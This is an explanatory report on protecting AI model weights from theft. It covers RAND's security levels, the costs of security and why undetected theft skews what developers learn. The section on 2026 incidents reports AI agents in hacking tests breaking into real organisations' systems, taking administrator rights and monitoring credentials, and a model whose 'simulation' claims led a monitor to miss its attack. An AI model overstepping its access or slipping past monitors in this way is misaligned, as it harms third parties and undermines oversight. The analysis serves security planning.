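# Undetected theft and how AI developers learn how much security is enough

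## Which security mistakes does an AI developer get to see?

Model weight security is the effort to stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Guarding the weights takes ordinary computer security and, because governments are among the likely thieves, a good deal of counter-espionage. Heavy protection slows work and irritates staff every working day, while a company with weak protection may have its weights stolen without anyone there noticing. If companies learn mainly from what they notice, they could end up protecting weights too little.

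### What a thief takes

A language model is a program that turns a user's words into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called model weights, and turns the result back into words. Training sets the weights through small adjustments over an enormous amount of text, and they encode nearly all of the model's abilities.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, from the American research organisation RAND, says that a thief who has copied a model's weights needs only two other things to run it. These are computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. The report cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with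 less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that many safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

An AI model is stored as a file, so a thief can copy it without changing the original, and the model goes on answering customers as before. The victim might find a trace of the copying, such as an odd login or a surge of outgoing data, but a theft isn't guaranteed to leave one. Size helps the defender, since leading models run to terabytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that fast bulk copying is easier to catch than a slow trickle, though if the trickle is slow enough, the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

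A developer cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen weights still run even if the developer retires its own copy or trains a better model. The closest documented comparison is deliberate release, where a company lets anyone download a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that hosting sites can take such a model down but nobody can recall the copies already made. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also loses sight of what people do with the model and cannot trace misuse back to a source. A victim of theft is, if anything, worse off than a company that releases a model, because the victim may not know that the weights were taken, or when.

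As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. Both became known because the weights appeared online. A government or rival company seeking an advantage would have little reason to post its copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 work also supplied the scale that most discussions of weight security use. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop. The sizes in the table come from RAND's original definitions of attackers, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints.

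| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack targets at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with good access |
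| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The wording gets more cautious at the top. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. (OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3, by the Financial Times account that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays.)

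A level is therefore a forecast about an attack. A developer can count its controls and hire people to try to break in, but it can only estimate whether those controls would stop a hundred specialists working for a year until somebody tries and somebody else notices. The experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2, where attacks are common and familiar, but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Such disagreement is to be expected when the people making the judgements rarely learn the outcomes, though the secrecy of state operations and the novelty of the problem could also produce it.

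### Mistakes in two directions

A developer over-secures its model weights when it protects them more than a fully informed comparison of costs and expected losses would justify, and under-secures them when it protects them less. The people in charge may or may not find out about either mistake.

| | The developer sees it | The developer does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Too much security** | Researchers wait for approvals, releases slip and staff complain, all for a control that stops no realistic attack | A researcher never proposes an experiment because the rules would make it too slow, and nobody counts the loss |
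| **Too little security** | An investigator finds the intruder, or the stolen model turns up in public | A thief copies the weights and keeps quiet, or no capable thief has tried yet and the weakness stays in place |

Most cases of over-securing are at least partly visible to the AI developer, while under-securing can go unnoticed for years. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a subset of the real ones, especially for advanced operations. Many of the national security experts it consulted reported that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

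The rarity of thefts, as well as their secrecy, limits what a developer can learn from them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new approval step takes each of 200 researchers half an hour a day and removes a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft. The lost time comes to 25,000 hours over a working year, and any manager can see it in the schedule. Without the step, the company would suffer one theft in fifty years on average, and if it discovered only half of its thefts, it would learn of one in a century. Even a company that discovered every theft would get very little feedback from its own experience, and undetected thefts reduce that feedback further.

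The top left cell needs a qualification, because staff see the burden of security but not whether it is excessive. Half an hour of waiting feels the same whether the approval step is useless or has just turned away a spy. Staff may therefore take the daily burden as evidence of a mistake, and their complaints would put about as much pressure on well-judged security as on wasteful security.

### What tight security costs, and who pays

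*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the top level. This preliminary draft, developed with AI companies, government partners and security specialists, calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, only machines in "weight enclaves" may touch the protected weights, and each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. A physical limit caps how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.

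Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so this makes them submit each small code change. It may be worse for people who plan large training runs. Training across several sites requires the machines to keep exchanging updates, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their bandwidth rule may make such training infeasible. They suggest synchronising once a day by carrying drives between buildings, but label this workaround speculative.

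The draft also restricts staff. It sorts them into five tiers of sensitivity, with increasingly thorough background checks that extend to interviews with the employee and references. Nobody may work alone in the most protected rooms. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

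Much milder measures already cause friction. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security and begun to vet staff more thoroughly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The company also kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* links to the protection of weights. It separated projects from one another, and employees could discuss the model later released as o1 only with colleagues cleared for it. The arrangement frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. SiliconANGLE reports that the security effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI could see this loss, which did not involve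 stolen weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, show most clearly how the burden grows from level to level. They study algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and compare them with weights throughout. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with twenty experts. They found little operational burden at the two lowest levels. The constraints become noticeable at the third, where staff may not use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable drives, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. The fourth adds air-gapped networks, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, review of social media posts and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At the fifth, staff can't work on protected insights remotely or belong to two of the top compartments at once, and they may have to live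 on site.

That list doesn't apply directly to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights, because someone can carry an insight out of the building in their head but can't do that with a file of several terabytes. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Higher levels probably still require larger sacrifices for weights, since RAND's earlier work on weights also describes growing losses of productivity and convenience from SL4 upwards. At SL5, for example, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

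The twenty experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its drawbacks mostly agreed that it was needed and that the drawbacks would be large. They disagreed about whether the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks in a given company, and nobody there can observe the benefit.

The burdens of security fall on different people within a company. Researchers lose time and miss out on ideas from neighbouring teams. On-call engineers can no longer use quick fixes. Managers who need new staff wait for vetting to finish, and executives have to pay for buildings and hardware years before any spy tests them. The security team hears everyone's complaints and has little to show for its work when nothing goes wrong. By contrast, no department feels a theft on the day it happens, and part of the damage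 would fall outside the company, on the public that a misused model might harm.

The two lowest levels of RAND's scale are cheap to implement, and Rinberg and colleagues report that checking a model's outputs for hidden data adds little to the cost of running it. The imbalance is therefore weak at the bottom of the scale, where the measures are light and the attackers clumsy. It should be strongest from SL3 upwards, because the measures that disrupt work most are meant for the attackers best able to leave no trace.

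### The claim in four links

The worry that this imbalance leads AI developers to under-secure their weights is really a chain of four claims.

1. **Theft can stay hidden.** An intruder could copy the weights, and the developer might not learn of it for a long time, or ever. Figures for dwell time, the gap between a break-in and its discovery, exist only for break-ins that somebody discovered.
2. **People misread a clean record.** A clean record is a period with no known theft, whether or not one occurred. Decision-makers treat it as better evidence of safety than it is. They may even conclude that their precautions were unnecessary, a tendency that goes by the name of the preparedness paradox.
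3. **The misreading lowers security.** Developers relax controls, or decline to add them, and end up with less protection than a fully informed weighing would recommend.
4. **This is happening at AI developers.** The mechanism accounts for a real part of how they protect weights today.

Any step in this chain can fail. A security chief may know that detecting no thefts proves little, and plan around what attackers can do. Or a company may misread its record but keep its security strict because a customer or regulator insists on it. Weak security at AI companies would not by itself confirm the claim, because their leaders might understand the danger and have decided that speed matters more, or that most of the harm would fall on others.

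## Could an AI developer lose its weights without knowing?

A company usually learns that its data has been stolen when its own monitoring detects the intruder, the thief demands a ransom, somebody traces a fraud back to the data, the data appears online, or an outsider such as a researcher or the police passes on a tip. If a state copied an AI model's weights and ran the model in private, the developer would probably find out only if its own monitoring detected the intruder or somebody who knew about the theft told the developer.

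### Thieves who give themselves away

Criminals often reveal a theft on purpose, because a victim who doesn't know about it won't pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to press the provider into paying. So such criminals can already move data on roughly the scale of a leading model's weights.

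Card fraud exposes the theft of card data because the victims complain. They see charges they never made, and their banks can look for a shop that all of them used. A stolen access key for an AI service also leaves evidence, because its use appears on the owner's account. But a thief who runs a copied model on their own computers pays for the electricity, and the developer receives no bill or record of the use.

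Spies want their victims to stay unaware. Anthropic also describes a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When the group took over people's WhatsApp accounts, it switched off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. Whenever security software recognised one of its tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the software stopped recognising it. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic could see all this only because the group was using Claude, rather than a model of its own, to do the work.

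| How the victim finds out | What has to happen | Would it expose a state running the weights in private? |
|---|---|---|
| Own monitoring | Someone notices a strange login or a surge of outgoing data, and understands it | Possibly, though the state will work hard to avoid it |
| Ransom demand | The thief wants the victim's money | No |
| Fraud | Misuse of the data hurts someone who complains | Very unlikely |
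| Publication | The thief, or someone who got a copy from the thief, posts the files | Only if the state loses control of its copy |
| Outside tip | Someone else learns of the theft and speaks up | Possibly, through a friendly intelligence agency or a defector |

Monitoring is most likely to detect a theft while the weights are leaving the network. Afterwards, the developer has only its old logs to check, if it kept them. A friendly intelligence agency that knows about the theft may never warn the developer, because a warning could expose the agency's spy.

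A developer's chance of discovering that its weights were stolen can depend heavily on the type of thief, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the developer's monitoring catches half of all criminal thefts within a year, and nine in ten of the criminals announce themselves in that time. If the two are independent, the probability of detection within the year is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 95 per cent. For thefts by states, suppose monitoring catches only one in five and the developer receives a tip about one in ten. If these are also independent, the detection probability falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. A developer that judged its defences by how reliably it learns of criminal thefts would therefore be much too confident in its defences against states.

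### Recognising a stolen model

If the thief offers the model to the public, the developer can ask it questions and compare the answers with those from its own model. Similar answers are only weak evidence of theft. Companies train their models with similar methods on much of the same internet text, so even independently developed models will agree on many questions. The internet also contains a lot of AI-written text, and a new model trained on it can accidentally pick up an older model's habits.

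Other companies also copy a model's abilities on purpose without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Between February and September 2026, Anthropic identified unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese AI companies. If a Chinese model sounds like Claude, distillation is therefore a likelier explanation than stolen weights. A thief can also reduce the resemblance by training the stolen model a little further to change its style and use another name. Comparing the two sets of weights would give much stronger evidence, but the suspect would have to hand over its weights. Researchers are working on tests that identify a model from its answers alone.

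Customers couldn't tell either. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic could discover this because the requests reached its own computers. A company that ran a stolen copy on its own machines could mislead its customers in the same way, but the developer would have no requests to examine.

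A state that stole a model might keep it to itself and use it to sort intercepted messages or write hacking tools. Outsiders would see at most the results, which the state might also have produced with a good model of its own. The developer would then have no suspect model to query and compare with its own.

### Copying that the developer can see

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later a copy could be downloaded through the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Users noticed that it answered much like a model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model.

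Meta and Mistral had both given out copies themselves, so these leaks are weak evidence of whether an AI company would notice an intruder on its own network. They do show how much discovery can depend on what the person with the copy does with it. Mistral might never have heard about its leak if the customer's employee had kept the model on a private computer. In the Miqu case, the model's resemblance to Mistral's was a clue, but only after anyone could try it online, and Mistral itself had to settle the matter.

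Distillation is much easier to detect than weight theft, because the copier has to keep querying the developer's model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, there were nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 23 million more exchanges in the same months to Moonshot. Someone who steals the weights only has to get them out once, and the developer has no record of what they ask the model afterwards.

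Even the records of distillation have gaps. The copiers hide behind resellers and false identities, so Anthropic has to work out who is behind thousands of accounts. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought some of its Claude conversations from data vendors, which had collected them from users of other services. In such a case Anthropic sees an ordinary-looking customer, and the copying happens later and elsewhere. Still, a security team can show its executives a count of 151 million exchanges. It has no comparable figure for stolen weights, which may affect which problem gets the funding.

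### An engineer at Google and a hacker at OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. He continued for about a year and took more than two thousand pages of trade secrets, according to the trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google first questioned him in December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first upload.

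Even then, Google nearly missed the theft, according to The Wire China's report from the trial. Security staff had noticed 66 uploaded files, and on 8 December an investigator spoke to Ding by video. Ding said that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own company, and had by then uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Later that month, someone outside the company told Google that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour after the tip, and investigators found the rest of the uploads in his laptop's logs.

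Google had therefore been storing the evidence for a year and a half. Its software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and Ding had copied the documents in a way that removed the labels the software relied on. He had also lent his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office while he was abroad. Google didn't notice that his laptop was connecting from China on the same days.

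A jury convicted Ding on fourteen counts in January 2026. The judge later threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026). The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and in September Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year.

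A model's weights are far larger than the few thousand pages Ding took, so the same kind of upload would be much easier to catch. But Ding was careless. Google found out about him because he advertised his knowledge of its systems at a public event to promote his start-up. An engineer who passed the same files to an intelligence service would not have had that reason to draw attention to himself.

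The other case, at OpenAI, shows that outsiders can remain unaware of a break-in long after the victim discovers it. A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff held internal discussions and took details about the design of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, Fortune (2024) reports, and the break-in became public only when the New York Times wrote about it in July 2024.

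For those fifteen months, anyone who judged the security of AI companies by published incidents would have counted them as months without a breach, and other developers couldn't learn from the breach. Inside OpenAI, it led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to warn the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said that the memo was not the reason.

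### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026

In the summer of 2026 both companies discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. These were not thefts of weights; neither company reports losing any, and Anthropic states that its models did not copy themselves out. The incidents are still the best public evidence on whether an AI developer notices an intruder on machines it controls.

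The developers had written transcripts of what the models did, which a thief would not leave, and this should have made the attacks easier to notice. Anthropic also found no sign that its models tried to hide their actions. But nobody expected a test to attack real companies, and staff probably watched the test machines less closely than they watch the weights. Anthropic ran its tests on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

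According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the warnings began almost two months before the company understood what had happened. The report calls the models "agents" because they worked on their own over many steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide that the test can continue |
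| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker's AI agents broke in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
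| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated traced the activity to the right test but missed its importance. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A developer could fail in the same way during a theft of weights, by finding an innocent explanation for an alert and moving on.

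Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion within days using software in which a language model sorts suspicious events from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Even with this detailed record of the attacking model's behaviour, the company couldn't identify the model or its owner, or tell whether it was a commercial model or a freely downloadable one.

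OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection a day later, when it found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its systems and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn how far its agents had gone.

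The agents had also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. A hostile intruder with the same access might have tried to switch the monitoring off or feed it false data.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Until the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic could at first reach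 only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's security system removed the program after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Although the library had caught the program, Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review of transcripts it already had. It found all three incidents in about a day once it had a reason to look.

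That review also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the test runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a group of runs that included the break-in. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report such incidents begin only when a company knows about them.

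Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The result is fairly reassuring, because the search found every case that Anthropic already knew about. The search would be less reliable for a case that looked different from those. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitoring software on the old transcripts, one type of monitor missed the incident with the malicious program, the incident the company considers most worrying, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

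## How long do intruders stay hidden, and what do the figures leave out?

A handful of incidents at AI companies can't show how long a skilled intruder usually stays hidden. Security firms see far more cases, because companies of every kind hire them after a break-in. Several of these firms publish figures on dwell time, the time from break-in to discovery. The best-known series comes from M-Trends, a report that Google-owned Mandiant has published since 2010.

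### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

The longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder back in) that suspected Chinese spies have planted in American law firms and technology companies. It went unnoticed for 393 days on average, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). A few very long cases can raise an average, so the typical stay may have been shorter.

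The spies hid the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network equipment and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. These devices usually can't run the security software that guards ordinary computers. In at least two cases, the spies copied whole virtual servers that held important login data and read the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never started. In several other cases, they had already removed the backdoor and investigators found it only in old backups, so a victim without those backups might never have learned of it.

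Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent. The median time to discovery was nine days when victims noticed the intruder themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) shows that both medians were a day longer in 2024, although the overall median was three days shorter. Changes of a few days from one year to the next probably don't mean much.

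Mandiant sells investigations and searches for hidden intruders, and some of the web pages that present its figures also advertise its services, so it benefits from alarming numbers. But it reported a falling median for more than a decade, which a firm inventing figures to frighten customers would be unlikely to do. The sample is a more serious problem, because companies hire Mandiant when they already have some reason to suspect a break-in.

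### How much of the long fall is ransomware?

The median time intruders stayed hidden was 416 days in 2011, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives 146 days for 2015 and 10 days for 2023, the lowest so far. This decline appears to be a great success for defenders.

Some of the fall in the median doesn't come from better detection. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the attackers have to reveal themselves, and they prefer to do it quickly. If ransomware makes up more of the cases, the median falls even when nobody has become better at finding intruders. The table compares the median with ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases. IT Brew's *A low dwell time reflects a high speed security landscape* (2022) supplies the share for 2021, and Help Net Security the one for 2025.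 Some of the reporting periods don't quite match calendar years.

| Year | Median dwell time | Ransomware's share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 56 days | 14% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 25% |
| 2021 | 21 days | 23% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 13% |

Ransomware contributed to the drop in 2020. The median dwell time that year was five days for ransomware and 45 days for all other cases. Without ransomware, Mandiant would have reported a median almost twice as long.

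But ransomware can't explain the whole decline. Its share of cases was about the same in 2025 as in 2019, yet the median was a quarter as long. Faster ransomware attacks don't explain the difference either, because most were already shorter than the median, and shortening those further doesn't change it.

There is also a limit to how much ransomware can lower the median. If 100 cases are ranked from shortest to longest, the median is around case 50. If the 13 shortest are ransomware, removing them moves the median to case 57. With 25 ransomware cases, it moves to case 63. So the 2025 median without ransomware was probably longer than 14 days, but a shift of seven places is unlikely to bring it back to 56 days. The same reasoning applies to the years before 2019. By SecurityWeek's figures, the median had already dropped to 78 days by 2018, before ransomware reached a quarter of the cases.

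But ransomware gangs aren't the only criminals who announce themselves. In 2025 attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent of all cases. Ransomware made up 13 per cent of cases, and the attackers announced themselves in 44 per cent of those, which accounts for about 6 of the 14 percentage points. The other 8 must come from other attacks, presumably in large part from thieves who copy data and threaten to publish it. If this kind of extortion has grown since 2019, it has shortened the median too.

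Better detection is the more hopeful explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Victims discovered 59 per cent of intrusions themselves in 2020, up 12 points in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. That share had fallen to 43 per cent by 2024, then recovered to 52. The share could stay flat even if victims were getting better at detecting intrusions, as long as outside parties were improving at the same rate. A change in the kind of company that hires Mandiant could also have shortened the median.

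For an AI developer worried about spies, the relevant figure is the median for espionage cases, not the overall median. In 2025 it was 122 days, which is not far below the median for all of Mandiant's cases ten years earlier.

### Other firms, other numbers

Two other datasets published in 2026 give very different answers.

| Dataset | Cases | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025 | Median of 14 days |
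| Sophos | 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees | Median of 3 days |
| IBM | 602 organisations with a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | Mean of 183 days |

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers many customers whose networks the security firm was already monitoring, and intruders stayed hidden in those networks for a median of two days. The median was five days for companies that called Sophos in after an attack. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) relays IBM's figure, which comes from interviews with breached organisations and is a mean, so breaches that lasted for years raise it considerably. IBM counts another 64 days until the victim has the breach under control.

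An executive can therefore read that discovery takes three days or six months, depending on the report. Neither figure is specific to a state's attempts to steal model weights. The victims in Sophos's data are mostly too small to resemble a leading AI developer, and IBM's average combines espionage with every other cause of a breach.

Even a short dwell time may give intruders long enough to steal data. In Sophos's cases, the attackers typically took the data 79 hours after the attack began, and the victim detected the attack less than two hours later. By then a developer would have lost its weights for good. Sophos's investigators also often see thieves who enter quietly, take what they want and leave without contacting anyone. In 84 per cent of data theft cases, the investigators could not say who was responsible.

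### Intrusions that never enter the data

An intrusion that nobody discovers has no dwell time, so no security firm can include it in a median.

Suppose hackers break into 100 companies in a year. Sixty of the intrusions are criminal, and the victims all find out after 14 days. The other 40 are espionage, and the victims discover only four of them. A report on that year would cover 64 cases and omit the other 36. Its median dwell time would be 14 days, because 60 of the 64 cases lasted that long. Espionage would make up 6 per cent of the cases in the report, but 40 per cent of all the intrusions.

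Better detection can make these figures look worse. Suppose the four victims of espionage each took 300 days to notice, so the mean across the 64 cases is 32 days. The next year, companies find 20 out of 40 spies, again after 300 days. The report now covers 80 cases, and the median is still 14 days, but the mean rises to 86. Readers would conclude that companies had become slower to find intruders, when they were finding five times as many spies.

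Something like this may explain the rise in Mandiant's median dwell time from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, and espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the hacking groups it observed. The dwell times are consistent with either more espionage in 2025 or victims discovering more of it.

Estimating the real number of intrusions from the reported cases requires the detection probability for each kind of intruder. For example, a report might list 100 cases, 16 of espionage and 84 criminal. Even if victims discover every criminal intrusion, the same report could result from very different amounts of espionage. If victims discover half of the espionage, there were really 32 cases of it, or 28 per cent of all intrusions. If they discover a tenth, there were 160, or 66 per cent.

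Neither Mandiant nor Sophos estimates in its report how many intrusions went undiscovered. Researchers could try to estimate this with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. For example, two teams might search the same companies independently, with the first finding 20 intrusions and the second finding 15, including 5 that the first also found. The second team would then have caught a quarter of the first team's cases. If it also caught a quarter of all intrusions, there were about 60, of which the two teams together missed about 30. This calculation assumes that an intrusion missed by one team is no harder for the other to find. In practice, a spy who hides well from one team will probably hide well from the other, so the true number would be higher than the estimate.

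Investigators can also learn to recognise one group's tools and then look for them elsewhere. Mandiant released a program that searches for a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, and some companies have found BRICKSTORM by scanning their old backups. Google expects more such discoveries for at least two years after its September 2025 warning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. Intrusions under way in 2025 may therefore appear in the statistics for 2026 or 2027, if at all. Such a search gives only a minimum count of one spy group's intrusions, and it is possible only after somebody has caught that group once.

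### When the records run out

Investigators reconstruct a break-in from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and file transfers. Storing logs costs money, so companies delete them, commonly after 90 days. A company that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers BRICKSTORM after 393 has no records of the first 303 days, more than three quarters of the intrusion. The median for Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, so more than half of them lasted longer than logs are commonly kept.

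Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that such a company can't determine how the spies got in or everything they did. In the BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues often found that evidence of the first break-in had disappeared. Some intruders also wipe the logs. According to Mandiant, a victim without proof of what the thief took may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

An AI developer could likewise know that a spy spent a year in its network but not whether the spy took the weights. Its managers might well describe this as a break-in with no evidence of theft. That would be true, but the evidence could be missing either because the spy took nothing or because the logs didn't record the theft.

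Missing logs also distort the dwell times. Investigators count from the earliest trace they can find, so they may underestimate the dwell time if the first months of records are gone. The error will tend to be largest in the longest intrusions.

Many companies keep logs for far less than 90 days. Missing logs were among the most common shortcomings in Sophos's cases, and the number of cases in which logs had been deleted too soon doubled in a year. This was largely because of firewalls, which control the traffic in and out of a network. Some kept their logs for seven days by default, and others for 24 hours. Here too, the company sees every month what it saves on storage, but it learns what the logs were worth only if it has to investigate a break-in.

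### Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, found intruders but didn't get rid of them. This became public in February 2012, when the Wall Street Journal published the account of Brian Shields, a 19-year employee who had led the company's internal investigation.

The hackers had been inside Nortel since at least 2000, according to CTV News' *Hackers had widespread access to Nortel's network*. They used the passwords of seven executives, including the chief executive, and downloaded technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails. Shields said the hackers had access to everything and only needed to work out what they wanted.

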